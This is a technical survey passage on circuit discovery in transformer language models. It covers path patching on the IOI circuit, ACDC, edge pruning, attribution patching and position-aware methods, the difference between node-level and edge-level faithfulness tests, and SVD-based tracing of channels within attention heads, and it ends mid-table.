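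Wang and colleagues looked at the queries to find out why the three name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They set aside the values and keys based on reasonable arguments rather than measurements. They didn't investigate the values because the heads appeared simply to copy names, and they didn't investigate the keys because "Mary" comes so early that its key probably contains little information about the task.

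Wang and colleagues found four heads by patching into the name movers' queries: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject, John. The claim that these heads steer the name movers' attention depends on this query-specific test. Ablating the four heads might have lowered the logit difference just as much, but it would not have shown whether they affect the name movers' queries, supply their values or write to the output directly.

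The same method led further back. Each step of the main chain uses a different input:

| Receiving heads | Main input | Sending heads | What the senders contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query at the last token | Four S-inhibition heads | Less attention to the repeated name |
| S-inhibition heads | Value at the second "John" | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads | Where "John" first appeared |
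| Induction heads | Key at the token after the first "John" | Two previous-token heads, L2H2 and L4H11 | Which token came just before |

The full 26-head circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when the main name movers are missing. On its own, the circuit reaches 87% of the model's average logit difference, but it is incomplete. By searching for bad cases, the researchers found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's logit difference up to 3.09 away from the full model's.

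Wang and colleagues also found a real case like the worked example. The duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 affect the S-inhibition heads through both keys and values, apparently in opposite directions, so an edge that merged the two paths would show only their net effect.

One query edge can also carry more than one kind of information. The S-inhibition heads send two signals: which name to avoid and which position to avoid. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues changed the names and their order so that each signal was either correct or inverted, or, for the name signal, unrelated to the sentence. They then patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the altered sentences. The results roughly fit

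$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore mattered more than the name itself. Both signals enter through the query, so separating the head's three inputs can't distinguish them. Later work looks inside the query, for example at the singular directions of the QK matrix.

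Researchers still use IOI as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways.

### Searching the graph automatically

In path patching, a person decides at each step which inputs to test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates this step with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, ACDC replaces one incoming edge at a time with its value from a corrupt prompt and measures how far the predictions move from the full model's, usually by the KL divergence between the two probability distributions. If replacing an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC discards the edge permanently.

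Most of the edges in such a graph come from splitting the heads' inputs. Counting GPT-2 small's layers from zero, a head in layer $\ell$ can read from $1 + 13\ell$ earlier components, namely the embedding and the 12 heads and one MLP in each earlier layer. The 144 heads therefore have 10,440 incoming edges if each head has one input and 31,320 if each has three. Another 1,171 edges lead into the MLPs and the final output, and 432 connect each head's query, key and value to its own output. With three inputs per head, the total is 32,923, the figure Conmy and colleagues report.

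How many edges ACDC keeps depends heavily on the settings:

| Task | Quantity optimized | Threshold | Separate Q, K and V? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Probability difference | 0.01585 | Yes | 68 of about 32,000 edges |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | KL divergence | 0.0575 | No | A circuit with 9 heads |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | KL divergence | 0.00398 | Yes | 443 of 32,923 edges |
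| Docstring, 4-layer model | KL divergence | 0.095 | Yes | 34 of 1,377 edges |
| Docstring, 4-layer model | KL divergence | 0.005 | Yes | 258 of 1,377 edges |
| Docstring, 4-layer model | Logit difference | 0.067 | Yes | 98 of 1,377 edges |

In Greater-Than, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the docstring task, it predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

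The Greater-Than result is the most impressive in the table, because earlier researchers had found all 68 edges by hand. The IOI results are harder to judge. All nine heads in the smaller circuit belong to the circuit found by Wang and colleagues, but that run didn't separate the query, key and value inputs. The run with 443 edges found negative name movers, which the higher threshold had missed, along with many heads that the original study hadn't identified. Conmy and colleagues also translated the hand-built IOI circuit into their split graph, where it has 1,041 edges. That number partly reflects their convention of connecting every head in one class to every head in the next. How well a method appears to recover a circuit also depends on whether one scores nodes or edges.

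The order in which ACDC tests edges can also matter, as we would expect from the worked example. Conmy and colleagues saw this in one of their experiments.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, test all the edges together instead. They also give each head separate query, key and value inputs. Every edge from a component $j$ to an input $i$ gets a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and the input becomes

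$$\sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big),$$

where $y_j$ is the component's clean output and $\tilde{y}_j$ its corrupt output. An ordinary transformer keeps only the running sum of these outputs, so the method stores each one separately. Training adjusts the masks to keep the predictions close to the full model's while removing as many edges as possible. At the end, every mask becomes 0 or 1.

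On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 small that were about as faithful as those from the next-best method but had 2.65 times fewer edges. It also worked on CodeLlama-13B, whose graph has 3.88 million edges. On a task with Boolean expressions, circuits with about 0.04% of those edges matched the full model's performance.

Training the masks together lets the method account for interactions between edges, but it could also miss edges whose effects cancel. In the worked example, removing either edge alone changes the output, but removing both leaves it the same. A search for the smallest circuit that matches the output would therefore drop both. ACDC tests edges one at a time, so with a low enough threshold it would keep both. The cancellation would rarely be exact over many varied prompts, so this matters mainly for small or uniform datasets.

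Researchers have not settled on one convention. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) gives every head three input edges. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) treats query and key computations as separate nodes. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which studies Gemma-2 2B, uses each head's input and output as nodes and separates them by token type instead.

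Separating a head's inputs matters when comparing circuits. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) used a modified version of Edge Pruning and found no shared edges between the circuits for two consecutive predictions. This is good evidence that the model makes the two predictions differently, but the circuits could still share heads. When each head has three inputs, two circuits can use the same head without sharing any edge into it.

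### Why gradients miss queries and keys

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests, which is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching estimates every edge's effect from a gradient instead. For an edge from component $u$ to input $v$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (\tilde{y}_u - y_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M,$$

where $M$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, and $\nabla_v M$ is its gradient with respect to that input. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the query, key and value inputs, so separating them adds little cost.

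The estimate works well for values, because a head's output is linear in its values when the attention pattern is fixed. In the worked example, it gives the exact effect of the values on the head's output, +1.34. Queries and keys pass through softmax first, which is not linear. For the query, the estimate is −0.42, while the true effect is −0.76.

The gradient estimate can be much further off. Suppose the first score is 10 instead of 2, so that nearly all the attention goes to the first token. A small change in the score then has almost no effect, and researchers call the attention saturated. If the two scores are made equal, the gradient estimate of the change in output is about −0.001, but the true change is −1.

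Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) showed in *AtP* that this happens in real models. They studied Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as separate nodes. In Pythia-12B, the gradient method ranked many important nodes far too low, and a large share of these were queries and keys.

Their correction is to compute the softmax properly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a corrupt query, they calculate the new attention weights and estimate

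$$\text{effect} \approx (A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial A}.$$

In the saturated example, the weights change from nearly (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the estimate is −1, which is correct. For a key, the method adds up the changes over all the queries that can attend to it. Correcting every query and key this way takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

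The full method, AtP\*, also corrects for cancellation between a node's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in either can make an important node look irrelevant. AtP\* blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. This cancellation happens downstream of the node, so the correction doesn't replace separate edges for the inputs of a single head. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts, but only the softmax correction for attention nodes averaged over many pairs.

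They also point out that a query may show no effect because the clean and corrupt prompts don't differ in anything that changes the query. A missing query edge can therefore result from the choice of prompts. This is one reason they kept each head's output as a fourth node.

### Three edges for every pair of positions

Most automatic methods treat an edge as the same at every position in the text. This can hide differences between positions even after the researcher has separated a head's query, key and value inputs. In the docstring model, an earlier manual study found that head L1H4 does two jobs at two different positions. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that their version of ACDC couldn't distinguish these jobs because its graph didn't separate positions.

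Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two ways summing an edge's scores over positions can go wrong. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so that the method misses an important edge, and an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. To measure the first problem, they ranked edges on IOI in GPT-2 small with and without cancellation across positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data.

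Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each head a separate node at every position. For a destination $t$ and a source $t' \le t$, it adds three edges:

- **Value edge.** Corrupt the value at $t'$ and keep the attention pattern.
- **Key edge.** Corrupt the key at $t'$ and recompute the attention from $t$.
- **Query edge.** Corrupt the query at $t$, but only in its score with $t'$, and recompute the attention.

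In each case, PEAP calculates the head's new output exactly and multiplies the change in that output by the metric's gradient with respect to it. Like AtP\*, it therefore doesn't rely on a gradient through the head's own softmax.

The number of edges grows quickly with prompt length. A prompt with 15 tokens has 120 pairs of positions, so each head gets 360 of these edges. But the circuits can be much smaller, because an edge that matters at one position doesn't have to be included at every position. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, PEAP's circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-independent ones. Haklay and colleagues also found smaller circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

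Position 7 may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues handle this difficulty by dividing every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and combining scores within each span. They can write the labels by hand or have a language model propose them.

The choice of spans affects how faithful the circuits are. For Greater-Than, the human labels put the first two digits of the start year and the last two in separate spans. A language model given only the text put all four digits in one span, and the smaller circuits found using its spans were less faithful. When the researchers also told it which tokens mattered most to GPT-2 small, it separated the digits, and the circuits became about as faithful as those based on human labels. There is no agreed standard for a good set of spans, so position-aware discovery adds another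 choice about what to treat as one unit.

### What separate inputs leave undetermined

Queries and keys are separate in the model's code, but the attention scores depend only on the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. For any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size, one can make the replacements

$$W_Q \to M W_Q, \qquad W_K \to M^{-\top} W_K,$$

where $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The two changes cancel in the product, so every score stays the same. If a model's queries were twice as long and its keys half as long, it would behave identically. The same is true of values and outputs, since one can replace $W_V$ with $N W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$.

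Experiments that replace a whole query or key, such as path patching, give the same result for every choice of $M$. But claims about the lengths of queries, the angles between them or their individual coordinates depend on $M$. For example, stretching one query direction tenfold and shrinking the matching key direction to compensate leaves every attention score unchanged, but that query direction might then dominate a principal component analysis of the head's queries.

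GPT-2 small adds position information to the token embeddings, so the full freedom applies to its heads. Rotary position encoding removes most of it, because $M$ has to leave $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$ unchanged at every distance $\tau$. This requires

$$M^\top R_\tau M^{-\top} = R_\tau \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

In the standard version, $R_\tau$ rotates the coordinates in pairs, each at a different speed. $M$ can then only rotate and rescale each pair separately, so for a head with 128 dimensions, its number of free parameters falls from 16,384 to 128. It therefore makes sense to ask what one pair of query coordinates does in such a model, whereas in GPT-2 small the answer would depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. If a model rotates only some of the coordinates, $M$ can still mix the others freely among themselves. Rotary encoding doesn't act on values, so it doesn't restrict $N$.

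Grouped-query attention raises a different problem, because several heads share the same keys and values. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 query heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so each set serves four heads. Changing a shared key changes the attention of all four. A researcher can make four copies of the key and corrupt only one to measure how much one head's use of it matters, but the model computes that key only once, from one matrix. A layer has 96 query, key and value inputs if the copies are counted separately and 48 if they are not, so two analysts could report very different edge counts for the same circuit.

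Sharing also limits how the matrices can be changed. If four heads use the same $W_K$, any change to it requires the same compensating change to all four query matrices. Their queries therefore share a coordinate system, so comparing them with each other is more meaningful than comparing them with the queries of heads that use different keys.

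## How the level of detail changes a circuit's score

The choice of unit also matters in testing, because researchers can find a circuit at one level of detail and test it at another. For example, they may select particular connections between heads but test the circuit by keeping or removing whole heads. The score then describes a larger circuit than the one they selected.

### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

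As *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) sets out, a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all the nodes with an edge to it. Suppose a search has selected a set of edges $C$. An edge-level test leaves those edges alone and puts a corrupt or average value on every other edge. A node-level test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, is more generous. It takes every component with at least one outgoing edge in $C$ and keeps all of that component's outgoing edges. If $V_C$ is the set of these components, the input to a component $v$ is

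$$\text{edge test:}\;\; \sum_{(u,v)\in C} y_u + \sum_{(u,v)\notin C} \tilde{y}_u, \qquad \text{node test:}\;\; \sum_{u\in V_C} y_u + \sum_{u\notin V_C} \tilde{y}_u,$$

where $y_u$ is an earlier component's output in the run under test and $\tilde{y}_u$ is the replacement.

A node-level test can keep far more of the model than the edges a search selects. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers with 16 heads each. A head in its first layer sends its output to 17 components in each of the 23 later layers and to the final output, which makes 392 edges. If a search selects only one of these edges, a node-level test keeps all 392.

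A node-level test can check whether a set of heads is enough for a task. But a circuit diagram usually also implies that the heads do the task through the connections drawn between them, and only an edge-level test can check that.

### The IOI circuit under different tests

Miller and colleagues (2024) listed six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

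| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| What to replace | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt | Average |
| Token positions | All positions or specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Remove information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupt run | Remove |
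| Which part to change | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it as a set of nodes. They replaced the heads outside the circuit and left every connection between the remaining heads in place. The previous-token heads could therefore still write directly to the name movers, although the circuit has no such edge. This test produced the 87% score mentioned earlier.

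Miller and colleagues repeated the test by edges, using a graph that gave each head separate query, key and value inputs. In a forum post about the paper, they put the average score at close to 150%. Faithfulness means matching the full model, so the ideal score is 100%, and 150% is further from it than 87% is. At 150%, the isolated circuit prefers the correct name much more strongly than GPT-2 small does. Some of the connections the diagram leaves out must normally weaken that preference.

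Variengien, a co-author of the original IOI study, acknowledged a similar mismatch in a forum comment on why results from causal scrubbing, another way to test a circuit, did not match the 87%. He thought this was partly because causal scrubbing selects paths rather than nodes, which makes it stricter, and partly because it replaces activations with values from other prompts, which does more damage here than replacing them with averages.

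Several smaller choices also changed the IOI score. It fell when Miller and colleagues used values from other prompts, and again when they ablated every token position instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out. It also depended on whether they averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 5, dividing the averages gives 117%, while averaging the two percentages gives 150%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which also gives the lower score on the IOI prompts.

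An average near 100% can also hide large errors on individual prompts. On some IOI prompts the circuit recovered more than 10,000% of the logit difference, and few prompts had a score close to 100%.

The docstring circuit has the same problem as the IOI circuit. Its discoverers specified edges and token positions, but tested whole heads at all positions. In that test, the circuit chose the correct argument name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. The score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues kept the heads only at the specified positions, so the circuit probably relies on computation at positions that the diagram omits.

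Miller and colleagues also showed that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, using a tiny transformer whose weights researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the token positions from it. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing the head uses, because the positions are the same in every prompt. Replacing it with zeros removes the positions, so the edge belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation.

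Differences in ablation method and level of detail affected an earlier comparison of search algorithms. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit by ablating with zeros, but their algorithms ablated with values from other prompts, and two of the three searched over nodes. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and made all three search over edges, every algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

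When someone reports that a method recovered most of a known circuit, it's worth checking whether the method and the original work on the circuit used the same kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges when the circuit is specified by edges, and ablating at particular positions when the circuit is specified at those positions. They think the other choices often have no clearly correct answer.

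### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) measures how much a node-level test can raise a circuit's score and how much edge-level circuits can differ while computing the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a task in which a model is given five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should predict the target word next. They built the corrupt prompts by replacing the repeated words with random ones.

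The rule is the same however common the words are. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word appeared in the training data, and drew all the words in each prompt from one band. They also used a control that mixed the bands in proportion to frequency. For each of these five conditions, they generated three datasets and ran ACDC on each one for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

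Their graph doesn't separate query, key and value inputs. The appendix describes "joint QKV treatment", and the edge counts match this: Pythia-160M's graph has 11,467 edges, the number with one input per head, rather than the 32,347 it would have with three. Their "edge-level" analysis is therefore coarser than that of Miller and colleagues. If the same earlier component affected a head's keys for rare words and its values for common words, the circuits for rare and common words would both contain the same edge.

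The circuits looked specialized, since in Pythia-1.4B two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of the edges found in either. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in every model above 70M parameters. When the researchers tested Pythia-1.4B's circuits across bands, those from the two rarer bands got 92% of the common-word prompts right, while those from the two more common bands got only 72% of the rarer-word prompts right.

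But two circuits from the same band shared only 39% of their edges, barely more than two from different bands. The gap was 1 to 3 percentage points across the five models, though statistically reliable. Most of the variation came from rerunning the search on new samples of the same kind of data.

### What the shared edges can do

To find out what the circuits had in common, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. The edges found in all five form a strict core. This table shows how often each model gave the right answer with its full circuit, and with the strict core under both kinds of test:

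| Model | Full circuit, edge test | Strict core, edge test | Strict core, node test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 30% | 51% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 62% | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 51% | 99% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 42% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 12% | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core gets 12% of prompts right when tested by edges and 97% when tested by nodes, which is the 85-point inflation the paper reports. This figure applies to the strict core, which is missing many useful edges, and not to the full circuits that ACDC found. Those circuits already average 88% by edges, so a node-level test could raise their score by at most 12 points. Still, a researcher who ran only the node-level test would have concluded that the strict core almost completely explained the behaviour.

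The strict core does badly in large models because it excludes any edge missing from even one of the five conditions. If a model has two equally good routes for some information, ACDC may keep one route in one run and the other in the next, so neither ends up in the strict core. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule to include edges found in at least three of the five conditions. This shared core closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70M parameters. The Pythia-70M results are harder to interpret because even the full model gets only 30% to 67% of prompts right.

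The researchers also report that edges specific to one band help the other bands almost as much. When they added a band's edges to the strict core, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on that band. But in all five models, the reported gains are within about 0.1 points of the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The researchers therefore seem to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the strict core, many of which other bands share. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, but it is little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

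The 72% result for Pythia-1.4B also needs explaining, since circuits found on the two rarer bands score 80% and 86% on their own inputs. The circuits for common words do perform worse on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the larger circuits include most of the edges in the smaller ones. That fits the finding that circuits for rarer words do slightly better on common words than the circuits found on common words do. "Interchangeable" is therefore a fair description of the mechanism, but it slightly overstates how well some of the individual circuits can replace one another.

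An experiment that doesn't use the circuits gives stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. At the best layer, the models larger than 70M parameters then output the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The success rate for swaps within a band was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps between bands. So by that layer, the models represent the answer in a form that works for every band.

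Other checks gave mostly similar results. EAP-IG, a gradient-based search method, selected quite different edges from ACDC, and its circuits showed no consistent advantage on their own band. But at the size of ACDC's circuits, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the models with more than 70M parameters, so the researchers also compared larger and more faithful circuits.

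The result may depend on the type of ablation. When ablation used values from other prompts, the circuits had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard this as an artifact because it disappears when they use zeros. But zeros reduce the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, which leaves little room for an advantage to show. With averages, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points. It wasn't statistically significant, but a small real difference between bands remains possible.

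In a second task, the models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, which suggests that the size difference was specific to the copying task. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison of node-level and edge-level scores.

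### A task with two real mechanisms

As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the method could also detect circuits that were not interchangeable. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of each prompt, the model had to either copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last token, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table.

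Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers ablated all the heads in the last three layers, and separately all the MLPs. In six models, ablating the heads ruined copying and spared the memorized answers, while ablating the MLPs did the opposite. The researchers therefore already knew that these six models used different mechanisms for the two rules.

ACDC's circuits reflected this in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked equally well on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and their accuracy at choosing the right answer over the competing one on the other rule was only 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The edges added for one rule did not help on the other.

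The two rules in the control depended on entirely different types of layer, so the control shows only that these tests can detect a large difference. They might miss a subtler one in a pretrained model, where two mechanisms could share most of their heads.

Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model computes something in two different ways. Testing that claim requires running each circuit on the other's inputs, and extracting each circuit several times to see how much it varies between extractions. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. This takes a lot of compute, since their 75 circuits and the search for suitable thresholds took about 736 GPU-hours.

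### Differences inside an edge

Conversely, high transfer between circuits can hide a real difference that the graph is too coarse to show. The graph didn't separate token positions, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, each circuit would include that edge at both positions, and the circuits would transfer perfectly. The researchers found only tiny differences between bands in how importance was distributed over positions.

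The study didn't test features inside a component. A head could write one signal for rare words and another for common words, in different directions of the residual stream, and send both along the same edges. Every circuit in the study would then carry both signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues found shared heads carrying different signals in IOI.

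## Low-rank subspaces inside and between heads

To separate signals that share an edge, researchers have to divide the directions each head reads and writes. Most take those directions from the head's own weights.

### Splitting a head into channels

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the attention score as a sum of terms, each pairing a query direction $u_k$ with a key direction $v_k$ and weighted by $\sigma_k$. It splits the OV matrix into rank-one pieces in the same way:

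$$W_{OV} = \sum_k \rho_k\, a_k b_k^\top .$$

The vectors $u_k$ are orthonormal, as are the $v_k$, the $a_k$ and the $b_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ and $\rho_k$, ordered from largest to smallest, give the strength of each piece. In GPT-2 small, each head has at most 64 pieces per matrix.

The head's output then becomes

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_k \rho_k\, a_k \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (b_k^\top x_j).$$

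Each term in the score multiplies one number read from the destination token by one read from the source token. Each term in the output reads one number from every source token, averages them weighted by the attention pattern, and writes the result along a fixed direction $a_k$. The terms come from the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, so they don't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for queries and keys.

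This allows one head to hold several channels. Suppose a head has two QK pieces with strengths 3 and 2. One source token has the value 1 along $v_1$, and another has the value 1 along $v_2$. If we ignore the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, a destination token with the value 2 along $u_1$ gives them scores of 6 and 0, while one with the value 2 along $u_2$ gives them 0 and 4. The head attends mostly to a different source in each case. But the channels aren't fully independent, because they share one softmax. If the destination token has the value 2 along both directions, the scores are 6 and 4, and the first source gets 88% of the attention.

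### Which direction connects two heads

The composition score of Elhage and colleagues estimates from the weights how strongly one head's output affects a later head, but it combines all the pieces of each head into one number. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that interacting heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random heads, so they calculated the score separately for each piece of a head.

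The known connections now stood out. One piece of the S-inhibition head L8H6 scored far higher on the connection to the name mover L9H9 than the head's other pieces, at five standard deviations above their average. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant piece each, and the duplicate-token head L3H0 had two in its connection to the S-inhibition heads. These connections run through queries and values. No piece stood out in the connection from the previous-token head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5, which runs through keys.

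To test whether the model uses these pieces, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and measured L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring piece from a single S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though it had little effect in L7H3. When they kept only the highest-scoring piece in each of the four heads, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the piece with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04, so the strongest direction in a head is not necessarily the one that matters for a task.

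They also replaced the output of L8H10 with multiples of one piece's output direction. Depending on the multiple, L9H9 attended less to either the first name or the second, regardless of which one was the subject. The replacement vector came from the weights, not the prompt, so this direction must carry the position signal that Wang and colleagues had found mixed with a name signal in the S-inhibition heads' output.

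The same channel also seems to matter in the Laundry List task, where a prompt names several objects, then names all but one of them again in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set the dominant pieces of three S-inhibition heads to many combinations of values and recorded which object L9H9 attended to. Each object had its own region in the three-dimensional space of these values, but with nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented. Moving the activations to the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. This shows that the channel can control the model's choice, but the model couldn't have made the same improvement by itself, because the researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the region.

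A search of the weights for other pieces that connect to L9H9's QK circuit found four heads that earlier work hadn't linked to it. The strongest connection comes from a piece of L8H3 that attends to words that could plausibly continue the text. For example, it attends from "eating" to "pork" but not from "drinking" to "pork". Adding this piece's output to the residual stream had only a small and inconsistent effect on L9H9's attention, so its role is still uncertain.

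### Tracing one attention decision

A composition score is the same for every prompt, but a head may use different channels on different prompts. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, therefore measured how much each singular direction contributes to a particular attention score. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts and examined cases where a head put more than half its attention on one source token.

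Franco and Crovella sorted the terms of each score into signal and noise. The noise is the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms are 5, 3, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.7, the last four add up to −0.1 and count as noise. The signal is the other two terms, each of which corresponds to one direction. In the real model, 20 or fewer directions usually remained, and often only two or three. They then checked which earlier heads had written along those directions at the two tokens.

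Their 2025 method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for a small set of earlier components and a small subspace without which the head would not attend to that token. It chooses the components and the directions separately, and it uses a linear approximation of attention. Its successor, ACC++, from Franco and colleagues, considers every combination of a component and a direction. If component $m$ writes $o_m$ at the destination token, its signal along direction $k$ adds

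$$\sigma_k\, (u_k^\top o_m)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

to the score of each source $j$, before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. These contributions add up exactly to the score. A similar calculation covers what components write at the source tokens.

ACC++ then ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight after softmax. It removes the top-ranked signal, recalculates the weight and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal that raises every source's score equally has no effect on the weights, so it doesn't count. The removed signals become edges in the graph, and the method repeats the process for the earlier heads that sent them. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupt prompt. Removing signals greedily doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, but the graphs are much smaller than those from ACC:

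| Task | Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| Gendered pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |

Most of the remaining signals use a single singular direction. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal in the IOI graphs, using the texts where the signal was strongest, and had a judge model test the description on other texts. By their statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A signal passes if the judge accepts its description more often on the strongest texts than on random ones, so a vague description can pass.

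Tracing each prompt separately showed that the IOI circuits fall into families. The researchers used 15 sentence templates, each with the correct name either first or second, and compared traces by how many edges and directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the traces split into two clusters by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed more numerous, smaller clusters that followed the wording of the templates.

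GPT-2 small's two clusters share many components, including L9H9, but L9H9 receives different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". L8H6 writes a matching signal at the last token, and L9H9 attends from there to the marked name. When the correct name comes first, this signal can't identify it, and L9H9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Analyzing only whole heads would suggest that L9H9 plays the same role in both cases.

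The clusters alone would be weak evidence of two mechanisms, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with little overlap can work equally well on each other's inputs. ACC++ avoids one cause of this variation between circuits because it doesn't search over a random sample of prompts. The difference in the signals that reach L9H9 is better evidence, though a language model wrote the descriptions of those signals and they are only suggestive.

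Franco and colleagues traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. Prompts again divided mainly by name order, and within each name order they clustered by language. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their syntactic distance (0.83) and with how distantly related they are (0.88), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

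ACC++ explains attention more completely than it explains the output. It stops at MLPs, so it can identify an MLP that wrote a signal but not what caused the MLP to write it.

### Several subfunctions under one label

ACC++ is meant to explain why a head attended where it did. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) instead looked for the directions in the whole model that are needed for a task. They applied SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and to the MLP weights, and gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while turning off as many directions as possible.

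| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence from full model | Exact match |
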